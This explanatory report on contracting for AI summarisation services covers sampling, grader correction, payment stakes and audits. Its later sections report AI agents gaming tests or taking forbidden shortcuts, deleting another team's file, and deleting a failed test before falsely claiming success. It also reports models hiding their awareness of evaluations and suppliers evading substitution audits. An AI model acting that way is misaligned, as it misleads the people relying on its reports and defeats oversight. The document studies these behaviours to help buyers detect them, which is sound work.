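This happened because the check marked a conversation as failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A separate AI grader had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but its notes had no effect on the verdict. Its scoring form also had only three categories, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". A buyer that sees only the verdicts cannot discover these flaws in the grading, so experts also need to check some of the outputs that the grader passed.

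### Clustered errors and rare disasters

If a hospital redesigns its forms, the model may misread the accident date in every file from that hospital. Such clusters do little harm to an estimate of the month's error rate if the insurer draws individual summaries at random from the whole month. They matter more if it checks summaries in batches. Suppose it checks 40 randomly chosen batches of ten, and the correlation between errors in the same batch is 0.1. The standard adjustment divides the number of checks by

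1 + (batch size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

so 400 checks tell the insurer only as much as 210 independent ones.

The GPT-5.4 study of peer reviews had the same problem because its 65,704 pairs came from only 82 papers. It calculated its margins of error by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs. Baig and colleagues found that one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. Without that limit, a model's judgment of one proposal could have determined much of its score.

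Errors also cluster over time, and random sampling within a month does not solve that problem. A bad update might cause a thousand severe errors in one day and none for the rest of the year. Three months of checks that find no severe errors provide little evidence about that risk, however many summaries they cover, because the event that causes the errors may not have happened yet.

Severe errors are also easy to miss when they are spread evenly. If one summary in 1,000 contains an error that costs the insurer thousands of dollars, a month's summaries contain about 100 of them, but a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. The insurer should check a larger share of the files where a mistake would be expensive, such as claims for serious injuries, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

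Even if an AI grader is too inaccurate to measure the error rate, it can help by flagging summaries for experts to check. An expert check is worth its cost if the chance of an error is above 25%, and among the flagged summaries it is 35%. Checking all 4,540 of them would cost $45,400 and catch 1,600 errors that would otherwise cost $64,000. This assumes that the grader finds expensive errors as often as cheap ones. It may find them less often, for example if they are mostly omissions, and a grader built on the supplier's own model may miss the kinds of error that model makes.

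### When the inputs or the model change

An error rate measured on a sample may not hold for other kinds of input. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI needed done. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of the company's own alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

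Changes in the error rate also affect the correction for grader error. Suppose the insurer reuses last month's expert labels, and this month the supplier switches to the cheaper model. The true error rate rises from 2% to 5%, and the flagged rate rises from 4.5% to 6.9%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels and λ = 0.35 gives 2.8%, because it starts from the error rate the experts found last month. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 5%. Lee and colleagues recommend it because it remains accurate when the error rate changes, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

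*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader's sensitivity and specificity can change a great deal depending on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics, the two scores were 0.67 and 0.64. In the worst case, using one model's calibration for both led to the confident but false conclusion that the better model was worse. If the supplier secretly changes models, the insurer's calibration may therefore fail just when the insurer needs it.

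A change in the files can have the same effect. If this month's files are longer and the grader's specificity falls to 0.94, it flags 9.7% of summaries at a true rate of 5%, and correcting with the old figures gives an estimate of 8.7%. The insurer can avoid both problems by buying expert labels each month for a sample of that month's summaries. Prediction-powered inference then works properly, and the labels are useful even if the AI grader is worthless.

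Even with fresh labels, the parties can't tell whether the model or the files caused a rise in the error rate. They can partly settle this by measuring the rate on each type of file separately and weighting the results by a mix fixed in the contract, say 80% short files and 20% long ones. In the insurer's bad winter, the promised model does as well as before on each type of file, so its rate at the contract mix is still 2%, and the supplier has kept its promise. If the cheaper model errs in 2.5% of short files and 15% of long ones, its rate at the same mix is 5%. The insurer should check about 200 files of each type, because a random winter sample of 400 would include only 80 short files, which make up 80% of the contract mix. This method corrects only for differences the parties listed. If the winter's long files are also harder than last summer's long files, the supplier will still look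 worse than it is.

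## Payment rules that make good service worth the supplier's cost

An estimate of the error rate protects the insurer only if the supplier's pay depends on it. At a fixed $0.50 per summary, the supplier earns $20,000 a month more by secretly serving the cheaper model, whatever the sample shows. The insurer can remove that gain by withholding part of the fee when too many of the month's sampled summaries are wrong. With 190 expert checks a month, it has to withhold about $27,000 in those cases, which is roughly half the monthly bill and less than a quarter of the $120,000 a month that a switch to the cheaper model would cost the insurer.

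### The payment for one correct summary

Suppose the insurer pays a bonus for each correct summary. The promised model costs the supplier $0.20 more per summary and raises the chance of a correct one from 95% to 98%. Using it is worthwhile only if

bonus ≥ extra cost / extra chance of success = 0.20 / 0.03 = $6.67

That is more than 13 times the price of a summary. The bonuses would total about $653,000 a month, mostly for summaries that the cheaper model would also have got right.

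Deducting $6.67 for each wrong summary gives the same incentive for much less money, since an honest supplier would lose only 2,000 × $6.67, or about $13,300 a month. But the insurer would have to find every wrong summary, and the deduction exceeds the fee. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, rule out such deductions by assuming that a supplier can go unpaid but never has to pay the client. They prove that if an output can only pass or fail, and the most expensive model passes most often, the best contract pays nothing for a failure.

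They also calculated the best contracts for three sizes of CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, using two sets of programming problems. The easier set required the higher payment because the largest model's lead over the smaller ones was narrower there. The insurer would also have to pay more if the cheaper model improved. If that model's error rate were 3%, the bonus would have to be $20 per correct summary, even though a switch would then cost the insurer only $40,000 a month.

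### Judging a month at a time

A single summary says very little about which model wrote it, which is why the bonus has to be so large. A month's sample says much more. Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, work out the smallest sum that will do when a client pays for a hidden choice between two levels of quality. Their example is a hospital that buys a trained model from a supplier who might save money on the training data. The client should pay the full sum if the test result is at least as likely under the better choice as under the worse one, and nothing otherwise. The sum required is

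stake = supplier's saving / total variation distance

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions of test results are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It also equals the largest difference any pass mark can make between the honest supplier's chance of passing and the cheat's.

With 190 checks, any count up to six errors is more likely under the promised model, and any higher count is more likely under the cheaper one. The promised model makes six or fewer errors in 91.1% of months, compared with 15.8% for the cheaper model. The distance is the difference between these, 0.753, so the stake is $20,000 / 0.753, or about $26,600.

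| Summaries checked per month | Most errors allowed | Honest supplier passes | Cheating supplier passes | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% | 95% | $667,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 74% | 28% | $43,800 |
| 190 | 6 | 91% | 16% | $26,600 |
| 400 | 13 | 97% | 6% | $22,100 |

More checks lower the required stake, but never below the $20,000 the supplier could save. The earlier test, with 200 checks and a breach at eight errors, needs a stake of about $27,100.

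With a stake of exactly $26,600, the supplier is indifferent between the two models because its profit averages $17,600 a month with either. With a $30,000 stake, it would average $17,300 with the promised model and $14,700 with the cheaper one. An honest supplier still forfeits the $26,600 about once in 11 months, or $2,400 a month on average. The insurer could return that money by paying 2.4 cents more per summary, and its net cost would then be only the $1,900 it spends on checks.

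A less accurate grader raises the stake. Suppose the insurer replaces its experts with the AI grader from the previous section, which flags 80% of wrong summaries and 3% of correct ones. The distance for 190 grades falls to 0.51, the stake rises to $39,100, and an honest supplier loses it one month in four. Machine grades are cheap, so the insurer could buy a thousand and bring the stake below $23,000. But if the grader flags 4% of correct summaries rather than 3%, an honest supplier would fail the thousand-grade test more than 40% of the time.

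The two-model calculation also leaves out a subtler way to cheat. A supplier can send one file in ten to the cheaper model, which raises the error rate only to 2.3%. This saves the supplier $2,000 a month and lowers its chance of passing the 190-check test from 91% to 85%. At a stake of $26,600, the lower chance of passing costs the supplier about $1,600 on average, so the partial switch is profitable. A stake of about $38,000 would make every such mixture unprofitable.

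Setting the standard too high can do more damage than setting it too low. In one experiment in *Delegated Classification*, the client used a small pilot to predict how accurate an image classifier would become with more training data. When the client underestimated the accuracy, the final result worsened gradually. When it overestimated even slightly, the supplier profited most by using the smallest training set available.

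The insurer could make the same mistake. If the promised model errs in 3% of its files, it passes the 190-check test in only 66% of months. Using that model would save the supplier about $13,200 a month in forfeited stakes but cost $20,000 in computation, so the supplier would earn more by serving the cheaper model. Before setting the pass mark, the insurer therefore needs to try the promised model on its own files, with some assurance that the supplier ran that model during the trial.

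### Deterring a switch or compensating for it

The stake can be much smaller than the insurer's loss because it only has to exceed what the supplier gains. Full compensation for a month of the cheaper model would be $120,000, or 2.4 times the bill, whereas the insurer can withhold $26,600 from the bill. Withholding part of the bill helps a buyer whose contract caps liability, and the two sides don't have to argue over which losses count as indirect.

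However, Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, raise the strong objection that if a payment is based on the wrongdoer's gain, even a small underestimate of that gain can make the harmful act worthwhile, and the harm may be far larger than the gain. Suppose the insurer thinks the supplier can save $15,000 a month and sets the stake at $19,900. The supplier then makes $5,000 a month by switching, and the insurer loses $120,000. A stake based on the insurer's loss would be about $159,000, and it would deter the supplier even if the insurer had underestimated its loss by 80%.

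This objection applies to the insurer, who doesn't know the supplier's costs. Saig and colleagues address it with contracts that need only an upper limit on the saving. In tests on code and chat benchmarks, using this limit instead of the exact costs raised expected payments by about 15%. Their limits were fairly tight because they could estimate open models' costs from electricity use.

The insurer can use the price as a cruder limit on the supplier's saving. A supplier that makes a profit at $0.50 a summary cannot save more than $0.50 by switching to a cheaper model, so the monthly saving is below $50,000 and a stake of $66,400 is enough to deter a full switch. Deterring partial switches as well would take about $95,000. That is no longer much smaller than the insurer's loss, and it exceeds the monthly bill, so the supplier would have to pay money back or leave a deposit. Deterrence is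 still cheaper than compensation, but much of its advantage depends on knowing what the supplier's models cost to run.

A stake sized for deterrence also leaves the insurer exposed to unintended errors. If a bad update made in good faith raises the error rate to 5%, the insurer loses $120,000 a month and recovers at most $26,600 of it. The insurer therefore also needs compensation or insurance for that risk. Whether a court would strike down the stake as a penalty is a separate legal question.

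### When the client can leave at any time

All these calculations assume that the length of the contract is fixed in advance. But most clients of AI services can cancel, and their decision to do so may depend on the results they get. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can make two sensible payment rules fail.

Paying for each success gives the supplier no reason to choose the more reliable model when a client has one job to do, such as proving a theorem, and leaves when it is done. The supplier receives one payment however many attempts it makes, so it prefers the model with the lower expected cost per success. In figures that Velasevic and colleagues take from a public leaderboard of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of 50 tasks at a total cost of $27.03, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% for $8.05. That is about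 $0.89 per success with Opus and $0.32 with Sonnet, so the supplier saves about $0.57 by using Sonnet. Raising the payment doesn't change this, because the supplier collects the same amount with either model.

The other rule pays only if every task succeeds. For a contract of fixed length with pass-or-fail results, it gives the right incentive at the lowest expected payment. It stops working if the client leaves after the first failure, because the record then always contains a failure and the supplier never gets paid. A supplier that expects this will use the cheapest model it has.

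The rule can also fail when the contract has a short maximum length. In an example from the paper, a good model succeeds three times in four and costs $1 per task, while a bad one succeeds one time in four and costs nothing. The client pays $2 if it leaves after one task and that task succeeded, or $4 if it leaves after two tasks and both succeeded. If the supplier knows whether there will be one task or two, these payments are just enough to make the good model as profitable as the bad one. But if the client leaves after a success on the first task and otherwise tries a second, the good model earns the supplier $0.25 on average and the bad one $0.50. This is because an initial failure rules out any payment, but the supplier still has to perform the second task, which costs another $1 with the good model.

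Velasevic and colleagues derive the smallest budget, meaning the most the client might have to pay, that works for every exit rule the client might follow. For each rule, they divide the supplier's expected saving from using the worse model by the total variation distance between the records the two models would leave at exit. The budget is the largest of these ratios. The client pays all of it if the final record is at least as likely under the better model as under the worse one, and otherwise pays nothing.

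In the two-task example, the budget is $4, and the client pays it unless failures outnumber successes. The good model is then at least as profitable for the supplier as the bad one, no matter when the client leaves. The maximum payment is no higher than before, but the client pays it more often. If the client stays for both tasks and gets the good model, it pays $3.75 on average instead of $2.25.

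A wrong summary is 2.5 times as likely to come from the cheaper model as from the better one (5% / 2%), and a correct summary is 0.969 times as likely (95% / 98%), so the insurer needs about 29 correct summaries to offset the evidence from one error. The supplier could save up to $20,000 a month, so for a contract lasting up to a year, a single payment settled at the end would have to be at least $240,000. Velasevic and colleagues note that monthly payments with refunds could replace the single payment, but someone would have to hold the money that might be refunded.

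Separate monthly stakes avoid this build-up. They work well with an insurer that cancels after a bad month, because a supplier making a profit wants the contract to continue. They work less well with a client that leaves once it has what it needs, because the supplier can then prolong a profitable contract by failing.

#### Betting against the supplier

To apply the rule, the insurer must know the error rates of both models, including one that the supplier would never admit to using. Velasevic and colleagues therefore propose an audit that needs only the promised rate. An auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, one graded summary at a time, that the service is worse than promised. The auditor's money changes according to

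new total = old total × (1 + λ × (promised success rate − result))

where the result is 1 for a correct summary and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the size of the bet. If the supplier keeps its promise, the bets are at best fair for the auditor, so the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The client can look at the total as often as it likes and leave whenever it likes without weakening this protection for the supplier.

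With λ = 1.53, each wrong summary multiplies the auditor's total by 2.5 and each correct one by 0.969, the same factors as in the calculation that uses both error rates. If the supplier serves the cheaper model, the total passes $20 after about 200 graded summaries on average, or roughly a month of checks. The fixed monthly test is much harsher on an honest supplier than this audit, because such a supplier has a 67% chance of failing it at least once in a year. The audit's extra protection means the client pays in more doubtful cases, so it must put more money at stake to keep the same incentive. The audit doesn't use the cheaper model's error rate, but the client still needs that rate and both models' costs to calculate the stake.

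Velasevic and colleagues tested the method with the leaderboard's success rates and costs. For Opus 4.1 and 3.7 Sonnet, bets close to the ideal size required little more money than the contract with full information. Another contract, designed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than 3.7 Sonnet, also deterred a switch to any other Claude model on the leaderboard. However, they also found artificial cases in which a contract designed against one bad model failed to deter another that was both less accurate and more expensive.

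These tests show that the calculations can be done with realistic inputs, but not how suppliers behave, since nobody paid a supplier under such a contract. The inputs are also imprecise. A success rate measured on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points, wider than the 11-point gap between Opus 4.1 and 3.7 Sonnet.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The insurer can easily afford $1,900 a month for checks, but a firm that buys only 1,000 summaries a month cannot. For this firm, the better model prevents $1,200 of losses and costs the supplier $200 more, so the two sides together gain $1,000. Checking 190 summaries would cost $1,900, which is more than that gain. Checking 50 would cost $500 and require a stake of $438, which is most of the firm's $500 monthly bill.

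*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme version of the problem. A good model costs the supplier $1 and produces $2 of value, while a bad one costs nothing and produces nothing. The client can tell them apart only by paying $1 for an inspection. To get the good model, the client must therefore pay $1 to the supplier and $1 for the inspection, which leaves it with nothing, even though honest cooperation would have created a net $1 of value.

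One proposal is to start with a free or cheap check and pay for a better one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. The insurer might have a program compare the dates and policy numbers in each summary with its database, then use the results to choose which summaries an expert reads. The contract would state in advance which results lead to an inspection and what the supplier earns in each case.

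Finding the best such contract is computationally intractable in general, and so is approximating it. The problem becomes tractable if the supplier has only a few models to choose from, or if the two checks are independent and the client wants the most expensive model. In the second case, an optimal contract pays for at most one combination of results.

In one experiment, Saig and colleagues used recorded answers to 805 prompts from three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The client could check for free whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and could pay $0.30 to learn whether a person preferred it to one by GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that a preferred answer was worth $2 to the client. Under the best contract, the client paid $0.03 for each long answer without having it compared. The client had short answers compared and paid $0.47 for each one that was preferred.

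This was enough to make GPT-4o the supplier's best choice. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers were short, so inspection cost an average of about 3 cents per answer instead of 30. The client's expected gain was $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection. When the researchers redrew the sample of prompts, selective inspection was strictly better in 90% of cases, by 1.5% to 21%. The advantage shrinks when answers are worth much more or much less than the assumed $2. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier could pad its answers past 250 characters to avoid inspection.

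A second experiment used 500 software bugs and six OpenAI models. The client wanted the supplier to use GPT-5, which fixed 65% of the bugs. GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the running cost, so switching to it would save the supplier a lot of money and be hard to detect. The client tested two bug fixes and could then pay to test eight more. When testing was cheap, the best contract had the client run the extra tests if both fixes had worked. At a higher cost, the client ran them only if both had failed, and at a still higher cost, the client never ran them.

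#### Inspecting at random

The insurer could do as tax authorities do, auditing a few returns and imposing heavy fines. If it ran its 190 checks in one month out of ten, chosen at random after the supplier had done the work, it would spend an average of $190 a month instead of $1,900. The stake in an inspected month would have to be ten times as large, or $266,000. If it inspected one month in a hundred, the stake would have to be $2.66 million.

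Saig and colleagues prove that no contract is the best one, because the client can always bring inspection costs closer to zero by inspecting less often and raising the amount at stake. In practice, the supplier could not or would not pay such large amounts. A sensible restriction is that an inspection may only reduce the payment the supplier would otherwise have received. The insurer could then withhold at most its $50,000 bill, so it would have to inspect at least 53% of months. Random inspection would save it a useful but modest sum of up to $890 a month.

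### Hidden effort as well as a hidden model

A supplier can also save money by running the promised model with less computation, for instance by cutting short its reasoning. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse a supplier that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens, and receives a fixed share of the output's value. As the share rises, the supplier gradually uses more tokens, but it switches models only when the share reaches a threshold. Raising the share without reaching that threshold therefore leads the supplier to use more tokens on the cheaper model. In the insurer's case, an avoided error is worth $40, so the $6.67 needed for each correct summary corresponds to a threshold of about 17%. This is also the smallest share of the losses that the supplier had to bear in the earlier example where both sides could be careless.

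Sreenivas and Larson had a learning algorithm act as the supplier, choosing between two small Llama models to solve mathematics problems. The algorithm switched to the better model at a share of 41%, close to the predicted 37%. For another pair of models, even a 100% share would not have made the better one worthwhile, because its extra accuracy was worth less than its extra cost. Their main theoretical model assumes that the client can judge quality for free. Adding a fixed cost for checking leaves the best share unchanged but can make the deal unprofitable for the client.

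### Repeat business

A client that cannot negotiate a stake still has the threat of leaving. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from AI models, can check them at a cost, and resell them. A customer who receives a hallucinated answer leaves for good. A firm keeps checking only if

cost of checking ≤ value of next period's business today × reduction in the chance of losing the customer

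If the firm does not value future business, it does no checking, and competition drives its price down to what it pays for the model. Otherwise the price must include a profit margin, since a firm that earns nothing from a customer has no reason to fear losing that customer. The firm checks more when errors are expensive for a larger share of its customers, which suggests that services for lawyers and doctors should be more reliable and cost more.

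The insurer's supplier makes a profit of $20,000 a month by providing the promised model. Suppose it values next month's profit at 99% of this month's, and the insurer has a 2% chance of leaving each month even when service is good. The contract is then worth about $671,000 to the supplier. Switching to the cheaper model for a month adds $20,000 in profit, so switching is unprofitable if it raises the chance of losing the insurer by more than three percentage points. If price competition cuts the profit from the promised model to $2,000 a month, the contract is worth a tenth as much, and switching is unprofitable only if it raises that chance by more than 30 points.

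Reputation therefore looks like a strong incentive for a profitable supplier, provided that the insurer's decision to leave depends at least partly on quality. Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that customers notice every hallucination, but the insurer rarely notices one. If it checked every summary and left after the first error, it would leave every supplier within days, so it needs a test here too. If it ran the 190-check test each month and cancelled after any failure, a profit of about $2,600 a month from honest service would be enough to deter a switch without any stake. But the insurer would also drop an honest supplier about once every 11 months.

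The threat of leaving is weakest when the supplier expects to lose the contract anyway, or when the insurer would find it hard to switch suppliers. Saig and colleagues point out that business clients often depend on their supplier for a long time because connecting the two systems takes technical work. A supplier that knows this can let quality slip further before the client leaves. A stake doesn't depend on the client's freedom to leave, so it is most valuable to clients who can least rely on that threat.

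### A trusted signal and a client with leverage

Every one of these payment rules needs a measure of quality that both sides trust, because paying for a measured error rate gives each side a reason to distort the measurement. The insurer keeps the money when the supplier fails, and a few errors can decide the result. If an honest month produces four errors in the sample, counting three borderline summaries as additional errors is worth $26,600 to the insurer. The supplier has just as strong a reason to influence which summaries enter the sample or to adapt its outputs to the grader.

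The models also assume that the client knows how results vary under each AI model, and that this variation stays the same during the contract. The insurer's pass mark must therefore apply to the fixed mix of short and long files described earlier. Most also treat both sides as indifferent to risk, which is less reasonable when one bad update can cost a supplier every customer's stake in the same month.

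Finally, the client needs enough bargaining power to get the supplier to sign such a contract. Saig and colleagues argue that businesses have more leverage than consumers, and Velasevic and colleagues suggest that clients could negotiate together. Judging by the large suppliers' standard terms, an insurer spending $600,000 a year probably has little leverage on its own.

A supplier might still offer a stake without being asked, to win business. A supplier that intends to serve the promised model expects to forfeit about $2,400 a month, while one that plans to switch models expects to forfeit $22,400. Because the offer costs a dishonest supplier much more than an honest one, it is better evidence of quality than a published error rate.

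## How a supplier can pass the test without being reliable

A stake of $26,600 gives the insurer's supplier a reason to do well on the monthly sample, but not necessarily to write reliable summaries. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain that when a worker has several tasks and the employer rewards only the one it can measure, the worker takes effort away from the others. One of their examples is the worry that teachers paid by test scores would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Their model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good, objective measure of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives.

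Suppose the insurer's contract counts false statements but not omissions, because finding an omission means reading the whole file. The supplier can run the promised model on its usual setting, or on a cautious one that leaves out anything doubtful and costs an extra $3,000 a month in computation. No summary contains both a false statement and an omission.

| | Usual setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
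| Summaries with a false statement | 1,200 | 400 |
| Summaries with an omission | 800 | 2,600 |
| Error rate under the contract | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Insurer's monthly loss | $80,000 | $120,000 |

If the supplier pays $3 for each false statement, the cautious setting saves it 800 × $3 = $2,400 in penalties, which is less than the extra computation costs. If the insurer doubles the penalty to $6, the saving rises to $4,800 and the supplier switches to the cautious setting. The measured error rate then falls by two-thirds, but the insurer's losses rise by half.

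A supplier can pass the test without being reliable only if it can lower the error count more cheaply than it can improve the summaries. A more capable model would probably make fewer omissions as well as fewer of the errors that are counted, so a count that leaves out omissions can still deter a supplier whose main temptation is to serve a worse model. The insurer should count omissions if it can afford to, and should be wary of tying a large payment to the count if it can't.

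### Better scores from the same model

A supplier can also raise its score without changing what customers get. The simplest way is to train the model on the test. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so a public test's questions and answers can end up in it by accident. If a model has learned the answers to a third of the questions and makes errors in 3% of the rest, its measured error rate is only 2%.

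Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests of AI models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Keeping items private may not be enough for agents with web access. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that models searched the internet for published solutions during a cybersecurity test. An insurer has an advantage because it can test with claim files that didn't exist when the developer trained the model. It loses that advantage if it sends the same files every month and the supplier keeps them.

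A supplier can also run many tests and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) described this practice on the voting site Chatbot Arena as it worked in early 2025. A handful of companies knew that they could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the top scorer. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions privately raised the best score by about 50 points. On the usual rating scale, people should prefer a model with a 50-point lead about 57% of the time. Some of the gain may be real, if one version is better than the others, but some is luck.

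The same trick would work on the insurer's trial before signing. If the supplier tries 20 versions of a model on 400 files each, and every version has a true error rate of 3%, the luckiest version will make about six errors on average, so the supplier can report a rate of 1.5%. The insurer can protect itself by retesting the chosen version on new files, where its expected error rate is still 3%. The monthly sample is safer than the trial because the supplier can't withdraw a bad month.

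The software around the model, often called a harness, can matter more than luck. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own features. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it.

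OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the higher of its two scores, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for that score. That is a little harsh, because a customer who uses the same features benefits from them, and the adapter run cost less ($19,000 compared with $26,000). But the higher score misleads customers whose systems lack those features or who compare it with another supplier's score in the standard setup. ARC Prize now publishes both results with the conditions labelled.

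The score also depends on how much reasoning the supplier pays for. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level. A supplier could therefore pass a trial at maximum effort and then lower the effort to save money. The contract should specify both the setup and the reasoning effort, and the insurer should run the trial through the connection it will use for daily work.

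### Agents that cheat and models that suspect a test

An AI agent can pass a test by tampering with the score or taking a forbidden shortcut. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Margins this wide make the ranking of models with similar scores unreliable, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too big to be chance.

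Cheating inflates a success rate directly. Kouremetis had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt for cheating. Without any instruction against it, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. The honest success rate was therefore

41.5% × (1 − 37.1%) = 26.1%

The strictest instructions not to cheat cut the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions than without them. A buyer therefore can't rely on instructions in the prompt to prevent cheating.

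Basing payment on the agent's own account of its work is no safer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* covers tests of five models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked afterwards about what they had done, the models said less than half the time that it was wrong. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because that model may have missed some cases.

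Such behaviour also occurs in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously overstated its success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. If an agent openly fails 2% of its tasks and falsely reports success on another 2%, a contract that counts only reported failures would put the error rate at 2% instead of 4%. The contract should count a task as failed if the agent broke the rules to complete it, and someone should check a sample of the reported successes.

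A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised most evaluations but seldom said so. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI technical report, December 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. This research is mainly about safety, and it doesn't show that models summarise claim files more carefully when they suspect a test. Still, the insurer can remove the doubt cheaply by testing with the same kind of requests it sends every day.

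Someone at the supplier decides to publish the luckiest score, but when an agent cheats, it is usually not because anyone decided it should. Developers often train agents by rewarding results that pass an automatic check, and an agent can learn to satisfy the check without doing the job. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

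An error costs the insurer the same whether or not anyone intended it, so the guarantee should cover both deliberate and accidental errors. A large enough stake deters the supplier from a deliberate choice, but if the supplier hasn't noticed a fault, the stake only gives it a reason to look. The amount the insurer can recover may also depend on intent, because OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifts the liability cap for wilful misconduct.

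### Serving a different model after the test

The supplier can pass every test honestly and then serve a substitute for the tested model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a version with altered training, or a compressed ("quantized") copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to use less memory. A supplier might do this to save money or, less culpably, to send requests to a less busy machine when demand is high.

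Most evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared answers from three of them with answers from the official services. At one reseller, the answers sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions by more than chance would explain. This is a reason to be wary of cheap intermediaries, but it provides little evidence about the large developers.

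The comparison used a method from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), *Model Equality Testing*. An auditor sends the same prompts to the supplier and to a trusted copy of the promised model, then asks whether both sets of answers could have come from one source. In the version that Cai and colleagues used, the difference between the two is

difference = S(trusted, trusted) + S(supplier, supplier) − 2 × S(trusted, supplier)

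where S is the average number of positions at which two answers contain the same token. Take a question with a one-word answer. If the trusted copy answers "yes" 90% of the time and the supplier's model 70% of the time, two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two from the supplier match with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The difference is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08, whereas identical models would give zero.

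The difference between real samples is never exactly zero, so the auditor shuffles the answers between the two piles many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

Cai and colleagues tried this and other checks against a supplier that wants to avoid detection.

| Check | Result | How a supplier can defeat it |
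|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It gives its family and developer, but no reliable size or version | Instruct it to give another name |
| Train a classifier on its writing | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, for compressed copies | Serve a compressed copy |
| Model equality test | Almost no power when 20% of answers come from the compressed copy | Mix the two models at random |
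| Rerun a benchmark | A compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.8% instead of 78.2% on a knowledge test | Recognise the questions and send them to the real model |
| Compare token probabilities | A much stronger signal, though software and hardware also affect it | Stop publishing them |

Even without any mixing, the equality test caught a compressed copy less than 20% of the time for the smaller of the models tested. It can also flag an honest supplier, because two companies running the same model with different software may produce noticeably different answers. An auditor could not rely on an exact match either. When Cai and colleagues set two open models to choose the most likely token every time, the output from commercial services did not fully match their own copy's output on any of 100 prompts.

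Compressed copies are hard to detect largely because they behave so much like the original, which makes these results less alarming for the insurer. A supplier that substituted a copy with the same error rate would overcharge the insurer but would not harm its claims. Quite different models are easier to tell apart. An earlier study that Cai and colleagues cite identified the model behind a text about 98% of the time when the candidates were unrelated, and about 80% of the time when they were different sizes of model from one series.

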